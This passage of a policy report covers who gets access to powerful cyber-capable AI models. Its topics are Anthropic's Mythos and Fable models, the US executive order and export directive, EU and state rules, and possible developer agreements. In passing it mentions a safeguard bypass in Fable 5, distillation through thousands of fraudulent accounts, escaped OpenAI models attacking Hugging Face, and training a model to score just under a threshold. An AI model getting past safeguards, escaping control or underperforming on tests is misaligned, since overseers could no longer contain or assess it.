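Organisations outside the programme still benefited from partners' patches, but they could not check their own code with Mythos. Businesses gained that ability on August 21, when Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, more than four months after the first partners received Mythos Preview. Most independent researchers had to wait until October to apply for Mythos. Few people outside Anthropic and its partners could test the company's claims. After the May update, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust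 it.

Some open-source projects still do not qualify for free scans. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says brand-new projects typically can't join and the service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This excludes many of the teams with the least capacity. But sending them more unchecked reports could make things worse, so they may need help fixing flaws before a better scanner.

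The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic promised access in June, and the European Commission confirmed in September that the agency could use the model, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations took five months in total. During that time, the Commission presented a cybersecurity plan for AI while Europe still depended on American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

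The delay used up most of ENISA's possible head start. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 on June 9, and on November 4 Moonshot published an open model that performed comparably in simulated attacks. That gave the partners about 21 weeks, apart from the suspension in June, and ENISA about 8. When ENISA's access became public on September 10, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for nearly two weeks. ENISA's access also did not yet cover the newer Mythos 5.1.

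Some organisations outside the United States did get access. The UK's AISI had tested Mythos Preview by May, and Anthropic's June expansion included organisations abroad. BDM reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 11, about a week after that model's release. It is unclear how much the wait harmed Europe's security, because that depends on which flaws ENISA would have found and whether European software makers would have fixed them sooner.

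### Comparing members with outsiders

Anthropic's totals do not show how many flaws the partners would have fixed without Mythos. Mozilla's increase from one Firefox version to another suggests that Mythos helped, but it may partly reflect more effort or better methods. Mosk studies whether Glasswing firms fixed more flaws before attackers exploited them. Answering that question requires figures from similar organisations inside and outside the programme.

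One approach is to compare how much each group changed. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be the members' typical time to patch a serious flaw before and after they got access, and let *O*₁ and *O*₂ be the outsiders' times over the same period. The estimated effect of access is

(*M*₂ − *M*₁) − (*O*₂ − *O*₁).

Suppose members went from 60 days to 30 and outsiders from 60 days to 45. Outsiders became 15 days faster without access, so only 15 days of the members' 30-day improvement count as the effect of membership.

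Anthropic's two rounds of admission offer a natural test of whether early access improves protection. For about eight weeks, the April partners had Mythos Preview and the organisations added in June did not. Because Anthropic started with some of the world's largest technology companies, a researcher would have to match organisations by size and how fast they patched before April. The comparison would still miss part of the programme's value, because outsiders also benefit when members patch shared software.

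For each organisation, the data would need to include the date it gained access, the serious flaws it confirmed, the dates of its patches, the share of users who installed them after 30 and 90 days, and any successful attacks. It would also need to include outages caused by patches, since these can offset the benefit of patching faster. Anthropic could publish these figures as averages for each group without naming a partner or revealing an unpatched flaw.

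## What governments have done to decide who gets access

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, and ENISA had to negotiate with the company for access to Mythos 5. Since June 2026 the US government has become more involved in these decisions, mostly through requests and voluntary agreements, though in June it issued an order that Anthropic had to obey. The table lists the main steps. None of these steps stops a foreign developer from publishing weights or an American from downloading them.

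| Date in 2026 | US measure | What it governs | Whom it binds | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive order on advanced AI | Testing, and early access for chosen partners | Federal agencies; developers may volunteer | None unless a developer volunteers |
| June 12 | Export control directive | Access by foreign nationals | Anthropic | None |
| June 26 | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol | Access by individual customers | OpenAI, by its own agreement | None |
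| July | Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Finding and patching software flaws | Nobody; companies volunteer | None |
| August | Unpublished review framework | Testing, secure storage and early access | Developers that take part | Officials have considered extending it to open models |
| September 29 | Accord on Super Intelligence | Auditing and internal controls | Six companies, "morally" | No known limit on publishing weights |

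### The executive order of June 2

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on June 2, rests on his authority over federal agencies. It sets tasks for those agencies but places no duty on AI companies. Trump had almost signed a stricter order in May. According to The Next Web, that draft would have required a 90-day government review before release, but Trump called off the signing because he feared the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

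Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also design a voluntary framework with developers. Participating developers give the government a covered model up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it, and work with officials to choose those partners. News reports often describe this, less accurately, as 30 days before public release.

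The review could therefore shorten the partners' head start. If rivals progress at the same pace regardless of when a model is released, a full 30-day review gives partners 30 fewer days before an equivalent open model arrives. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, so the review would take up between a seventh and a quarter of the head start. Federal agencies can use those days to protect their own systems, but software companies outside the government cannot.

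The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company left off the partner list cannot sue under it. The classified tests measure only cyber abilities, so the review would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for US legislators, warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the testing period is too short. It also points out that federal systems holding details of models and cyber threats would be a new target for attackers.

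Another part of the order could widen access beyond large technology companies. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

### The directive of June 12

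Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials acted after Amazon's chief executive told them about the bypass that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

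Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., and it took effect immediately. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Even a nationality check at login would have missed some users. As Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, many people reach a model through another company's software, which may send requests to the model automatically.

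Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that recalling models across the industry for such bypasses would essentially halt all new releases. The company still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

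Later tests supported Anthropic's view of the bypass. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

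Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Hostility toward Anthropic may have influenced the directive, but it does not explain why the government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model two weeks later.

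Others blamed Anthropic for advertising how dangerous its models were. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare says these letters take effect without the public consultation that a general rule requires. It considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. According to Just Security, Commerce sends these letters fairly regularly about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig calls the June directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

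Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the rules fit. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the directive covered foreign nationals from every country, including close allies. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

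Even if the government has the authority to control the two models, it is unclear whether letting someone use them counts as exporting them. US rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Fable 5 user receives the model's answers but not its weights or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department bureau that administers the rules explained that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover.

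Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to release because of the risk of distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this risk to the way skilled people can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program. The rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs despite that possibility. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation may not make access to a model an export.

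The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the question of release, because users plainly receive the answers. But the directive applied to the models themselves and named no such items.

If using a hosted model is not a release, Commerce had no authority to keep the models from foreign nationals inside the United States. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the directive on this point. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

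Sending published weights abroad probably would be an export, because anyone who receives them has the technology itself. But the export rules exempt widely distributed software, and Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. The government could therefore shut off Fable 5, whose developer was monitoring its users, but not GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the same month and which anyone could run unmonitored.

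### How access returned

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Reddie reports that the government dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. At that point the company was still working with officials to readmit its foreign Glasswing partners.

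For several days, nobody could use Fable 5, but selected American organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted the chosen users more than the safeguards. However, defenders who relied on Fable 5 and were not selected had access to neither model.

When Anthropic restored access, it promised the government earlier and broader access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and advance copies of its threat reports. Some of these promises continued nearly two years of cooperation, so the directive was not the only reason for them. But the government had just shown that it could shut down Anthropic's best models within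 hours, which gave the company a strong reason to cooperate.

Anthropic also asked for laws that apply equally to all frontier developers. A directive addressed to one company lets its rivals keep selling similar models.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to a small group of customers. The government had asked it to start this way. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared customers' names with officials, who gave feedback. The first list had about 20 customers, fewer than half the number of organisations Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing in April. The Next Web (2026) calls GPT-5.6 Sol the first American frontier model launched under a government-managed access list.

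No known law or order required this. The executive order had asked for a framework by August 1, and agencies had not finished it. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and said in its announcement only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved each customer's access. The difference between informing officials and needing their approval may have mattered little in practice, because after the directive against Anthropic, OpenAI had reason to treat an official objection as a refusal.

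OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making the arrangement permanent, arguing that it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had agreed to a short preview because it considered this the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and it hoped to develop a repeatable process with the administration.

The limit was stricter than OpenAI's own safety rules required. Sol had not reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete one without human help. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

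Sol was less capable than GPT-6 Astra but started under tighter limits. Astra did reach the Critical level, yet it was due to go to paying customers within days. Officials may have tested Astra earlier under the framework they finished in August, so the shorter public delay does not prove they examined it less carefully.

US Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was choosing who could use Sol "company by company", without a law, a set process or oversight. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's wider approach a "backdoor licensing regime". A formal licensing system would at least need criteria that a rejected applicant could challenge. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process, which suggests that it also wanted to know in advance what officials would require.

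### The clearinghouse and the partner list

In July the government launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the executive order had called for. Companies take part voluntarily. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun to collect and rank reported flaws and to coordinate the scans that verify them. The order also gives it a role in distributing patches. The clearinghouse could help with the backlog that Glasswing created, especially where several companies would otherwise scan the same code and send duplicate reports.

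The announcement did not mention choosing who could use AI models. But *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' copy of a CNBC story, cites two unnamed people as saying that the government had started to dictate which organisations got the latest models. Quartz (2026), also relying on CNBC, adds that Gold Eagle would have the authority to decide. In *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates takes the view that the clearinghouse leaves the separate model review process unchanged.

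The executive order supports the law firm's reading. It puts patching and partner selection in different sections, and only the section on partner selection deals with early access to models. This does not settle whether the government controls partner selection, whichever office does the work. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber programme, now need government approval.

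A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' AI releases, and the White House maintains that participation is voluntary. This can be true even if officials decide who receives a model first, because a developer could still release it to the public later without their permission. But the government had already asked OpenAI to delay a general release and forced Anthropic to withdraw one. The denial describes the administration's formal powers more convincingly than its influence.

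The order also leaves unclear how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, naming no criteria beyond promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. In early August, Axios could not establish who would qualify or whether any foreign government would (*Scoop*, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Early access helps a company protect its systems, but it also has commercial value because the company can build products on a new model before its competitors can.

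### A framework that few people have read

On August 1, the administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models, and it went over the framework with companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies in the process would receive the details. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

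According to the parts of it that leaked, developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, limit employees' access to it and keep detailed logs of who used it. These precautions would reduce the risk that someone steals the model before its safeguards are ready. But a company that has not seen the rules can't prepare for them. It also may not know whom to ask, because officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review instead of one office.

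Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework will probably change as the technology develops. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepts that the government may need to classify its tests but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works", The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reports. Publishing the exact tests could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. The government could publish the deadlines, the criteria for partners and a way to appeal without that risk.

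In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The preview mostly left out smaller and open-source companies, although Fortune (2026) reports that various smaller firms attended the August meeting alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) also reports discontent among smaller developers.

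The Daily Signal reports that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. The government could then test the weights before publication, and selected defenders could get the model first, much as Z.ai arranged for GLM-5.3. An American developer such as Amazon might agree, but Z.ai and Moonshot would have little reason to give the NSA their unreleased models.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

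On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord and circulated a draft. It included no penalties or timetable. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for stricter rules.

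The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on December 3. By December 31, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it will introduce internal controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for those controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". The controls are a response to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models.

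The accord does not determine who may use a model or who gets it first. An auditor might find that a company had broken its own access rules, but the only known consequences would be embarrassment and pressure from the government.

### A public check, or an informal licence

One advantage of the US measures is that government officials answer to elected leaders and can weigh dangers that a company has no duty to consider. They also have classified information about who might misuse a model. In April, Anthropic gave early access mainly to large technology firms, while the June order directed CISA to consider small hospitals and utilities too.

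But voters cannot judge a partner list without knowing its criteria, and a company that officials leave out has no published reasons to challenge. The government also has its own interest in who gets access. A presidential memorandum of June 5 directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

US access decisions also disadvantage allies. Dean Ball, who briefly worked for the Trump administration, criticised it for favouring exports of advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks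 OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

A country may reasonably protect its own networks first. But AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. If AISI's testers have to wait for the US review, developers may lose some of that help before launch, and American customers would be exposed to any weakness the British testers would have caught.

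### Rules in other jurisdictions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act excuses many open-source developers from some paperwork, but not those whose models pose systemic risk. A developer must therefore assess a powerful model before publishing its weights, but doesn't need a licence to publish them.

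The Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power covers foreign open-weight models if their developers offer them in the EU. The Commission could fine a developer or have a model removed from European platforms, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded. The Act does not entitle European defenders to use a model that an American company withholds, as ENISA's five months of negotiations show.

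China regulates AI services more closely than the publication of model weights. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 2023, require security assessments and registration for public services that could influence opinion. They exempt developers who do not offer a service to the public in China. In July 2025 the government's Global AI Governance Action Plan endorsed international open-source cooperation. These policies favour open release, though the government could change them.

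American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

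None of these state requirements obliges a developer to restrict access. California's SB 53 does make voluntary restrictions somewhat enforceable, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promised to release a certain kind of model only to verified users and broke that promise, the state could seek a fine. But the company could change the promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons. The law also applies to open weights, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. A smaller foreign developer could still fall below the revenue threshold for the strictest duties.

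International declarations have been weaker. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to one another about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The call does not restrict access to any model, open or closed.

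Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal is not binding. Of these measures outside Washington, only the EU's AI Act lets a public authority take a model off the market because of its systemic risk.

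### What governments can add

Governments can compel companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. The Commerce Department's letter took Fable 5 off the market in an evening, while Anthropic had no way to make another developer withdraw a comparable model. A law could apply the same test to every developer in a country and let courts correct officials' mistakes. Governments can also punish people who misuse a model, while a developer can do little more than close their accounts. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which could deter attackers whichever model they use.

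Intelligence agencies may know what developers cannot learn from their own records, such as which states are trying to steal weights or whether a prospective partner is secretly working for one of them. Developers can also inform governments. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, and that the companies had told the US government first. The NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States also briefed Britain. The companies withheld their methods, but governments could coordinate the response and warn defenders without giving them the models.

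Agreements between states could make such cooperation more dependable. For example, the United States and Britain could agree in advance when each country's testers receive a new model, so British access would not depend on a new White House decision each time. The Congressional Research Service compares the June order's treatment of advanced AI with the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. Each member still decides what to license under its own laws, and China is not a member.

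That absence matters because the leading open-weight models for cyber work have come from Chinese companies, and only the Chinese government can order those companies not to publish the weights.

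## What developers could agree among themselves

Companies could agree, without waiting for a government, on when to restrict a model, who should get access and what to tell one another about misuse. But each would have a reason to break the agreement while the others kept it.

### The temptation to release

Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally capable models. Each can restrict its model to vetted defenders or release it to everyone. The table shows illustrative results, with A's first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

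| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The numbers could stand for sales plus safety. A developer that restricts its model earns 1 from its few customers. One that releases its model earns 4 if it has the open market to itself and 2 if it shares the market. If both restrict, each also gains 2 in safety, because attackers have to wait. If either releases, attackers have what they need and neither developer gets the safety gain.

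If B restricts, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by restricting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by restricting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both restricted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty above 1 for releasing reverses the choice. With a penalty of 1.5, A gets 2.5 by releasing and 3 by not releasing if B does not release, or 0.5 by releasing and 1 by not releasing if B does. The penalty could be a payment set by contract or exclusion from warnings that the other developers share.

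Repetition can also give developers a reason to keep the agreement. A developer that breaks it gains 1 now, but loses 1 with every later model if its rival stops restricting too. It then does better by keeping the agreement if, after each model, the two are more likely than not to face the same choice again.

If a third developer that has not signed the agreement publishes the weights of a comparable model, A and B still give up the same sales. But attackers don't have to wait as long, so only part of the safety gain remains.

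| Share of the safety gain left | Result for each if both restrict | Advantage over both releasing | Penalty needed to deter release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no outsider) | 3 | 1 | Above 1 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 0.5 | Above 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | Above 2 |
| 0% | 1 | −1 | Above 3 |

The outsider makes the agreement less valuable and harder to enforce. Once half the safety gain is lost, A and B do no better by restricting their models than by releasing them. The weakest-link argument for common rules therefore applies to voluntary agreements too. Voluntary restraint works best while the companies that agree to it are well ahead of everyone else.

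### A common threshold

Developers could agree on a test and a score above which they would release a model only to vetted users for a set period. For example, a threshold of 50% on ExploitBench would have covered Claude Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5. An outside tester would have to decide borderline cases, because scores vary between runs. The agreement could also end the restriction as soon as an open-weight model passed the same threshold, since the developers would then be giving up sales for little benefit.

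Each company now sets its own threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied its own "critical" threshold to GPT-6 Astra. Another company could have judged the same model differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety and security, published a brief on thresholds in February 2025, but its members still use their own.

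A common threshold would also make distillation harder. A rival can copy a new ability from any model that has it, so one company's restriction achieves little if another sells a similar model to anyone. Anthropic says that Z.ai switched from Fable 5 to less protected models. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said Moonshot distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3. If he is right, safeguards on a generally released model are not enough to prevent distillation, and the threshold would have to keep such models off general release for a time.

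### Shared standards for vetting users

Anthropic and OpenAI ask for similar evidence at similar levels of access, but each checks its own applicants. Under a shared standard, both would require the same proof of identity, employer and authority to test a system, and each could accept the other's approvals. A small security firm would then go through one check instead of two. If one company rejected an applicant for good reason, the applicant could not simply turn to a less careful company.

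Accepting each other's approvals would also spread mistakes. Someone who deceived one company would get into every programme, and a researcher whom one company wrongly rejected might be unable to get access anywhere else. Developers could avoid most of this by agreeing on minimum evidence while making their own decisions. So far they have announced separate programmes but no common standard.

### Warnings about accounts and distillation

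Developers have gone furthest in exchanging warnings, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the members signed in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as people who try to get unauthorised access
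- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biology or hacking

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures by February 2026, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. The update includes no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much misuse the exchange has prevented.

One company's records may not be enough to detect distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) described how Chinese developers spread their requests over several AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch automatically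 when one route closes. If the first company to notice an attack warned the others, they could look for the same pattern before the operators moved on.

In April, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later told Congress that fear of competition law had made its members cautious even about discussing detection. Just Security quotes him as saying that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

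The Forum's membership is another limit. Neither Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, nor any startup belongs to it. Someone banned by all six members can still go to a developer that never received the warning. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

### Joint notice of dangerous findings

A model may find something too dangerous to publish, and developers could agree in advance whom to tell and what to withhold. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this with the weaknesses in cryptography they announced on December 5. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld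 their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The statement still gave defenders enough to act on, because they can replace the vulnerable cryptography without knowing how an attack works. It said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics, and urged everyone to switch to them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

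Anthropic had acted differently in July, when it published two attacks that put no system in use at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Publication let other cryptographers check the attacks at little risk to the public.

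Agreement was easier in December partly because neither company sells attacks on cryptography and both rely on it, so publishing first would have brought prestige but few sales. Each already had its own finding, so neither had to persuade the other that the danger was real. They also reported to the same government, which could coordinate the announcement.

Ten companies would find it harder than two to keep such a secret. If each has a 95% chance of keeping it, independently of the others, the chance that none reveals it is 90% with two companies and 60% with ten. If the secret gets out, a company that kept it would have nine others to suspect instead of one, so punishing the right one is harder. Some of the ten might not have found the weakness, and asking them to promise silence would reveal that there was something to find.

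Large groups can agree more easily when their members have to give up little. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). No signatory had to give up a product. The December agreement required a little more, but the companies were withholding research results rather than a model that customers were waiting to buy.

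### Promises that depend on others

A developer that fears being the only one to hold back could make a conditional promise. It might offer to keep any model above a certain threshold under trusted access for 90 days if every other company with a comparable model did the same. The promise would take effect only when all of them had signed, so no company would risk getting a payoff of 1 while a rival that had never agreed got 4.

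Companies would still be tempted to cheat after signing an agreement that takes effect only once all of them have signed, so it would need a penalty or the prospect of future cooperation to deter them. The condition also gives the last company to sign a lot of power, because its refusal releases everyone else. An agreement that took effect when, say, four of five companies had signed would be easier to start but would leave the fifth free to take the others' customers.

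Existing safety policies contain conditions that depend on what rivals do, but several of them allow a company to relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. A new agreement would instead have to commit each company to more restraint when its rivals join in.

Amodei has tried going first without a condition, hoping that competitors will follow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a leading company draws its rivals into a faster race for capability as well as a race for safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. A conditional promise would avoid part of his objection, since a company could make one without being in the lead.

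### Terms for companies that host open models

Because few people can run the largest open models on their own machines, cloud companies could enforce some conditions even after a developer publishes the weights. They could agree to check customers who want to use powerful open models for security work, screen their requests, keep records for a limited time and share warnings about abuse. A developer could also write such duties into its licence, though this would work only with hosts that respect the licence.

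Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large cloud businesses and already belong to the Forum, so an agreement among a few companies could cover much of the market. It would affect casual attackers most, because they are the least likely to own enough chips. An intelligence service could use its own machines, and a criminal group could look for a host in another country.

Companies that host GLM-5.3 can currently leave out Z.ai's own screening of requests, and none blocked the researchers who used the model to attack Firefox. Stricter screening could also block defenders, as closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's staff in July. Hosts would therefore need a quick way to approve customers who are investigating a break-in.

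### Competition law

Some of these agreements may be illegal. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. Just Security warns that a coordinated limit on releases could resemble such an agreement, which US courts may condemn without examining its effects. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing how they harm competition against how they help it, but public safety has been a poor defence there too. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

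The antitrust risk is probably much lower for technical warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress wrote that protection into law in 2015. But the 2015 law does not cover newer risks such as distillation. In late 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Companies can still ask the agencies about a particular plan, but a reply often takes months.

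Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July to settle the matter, U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

- exchanging information or help in good faith to deal with listed security risks, which include distillation by Chinese entities and help with biological or cyber weapons
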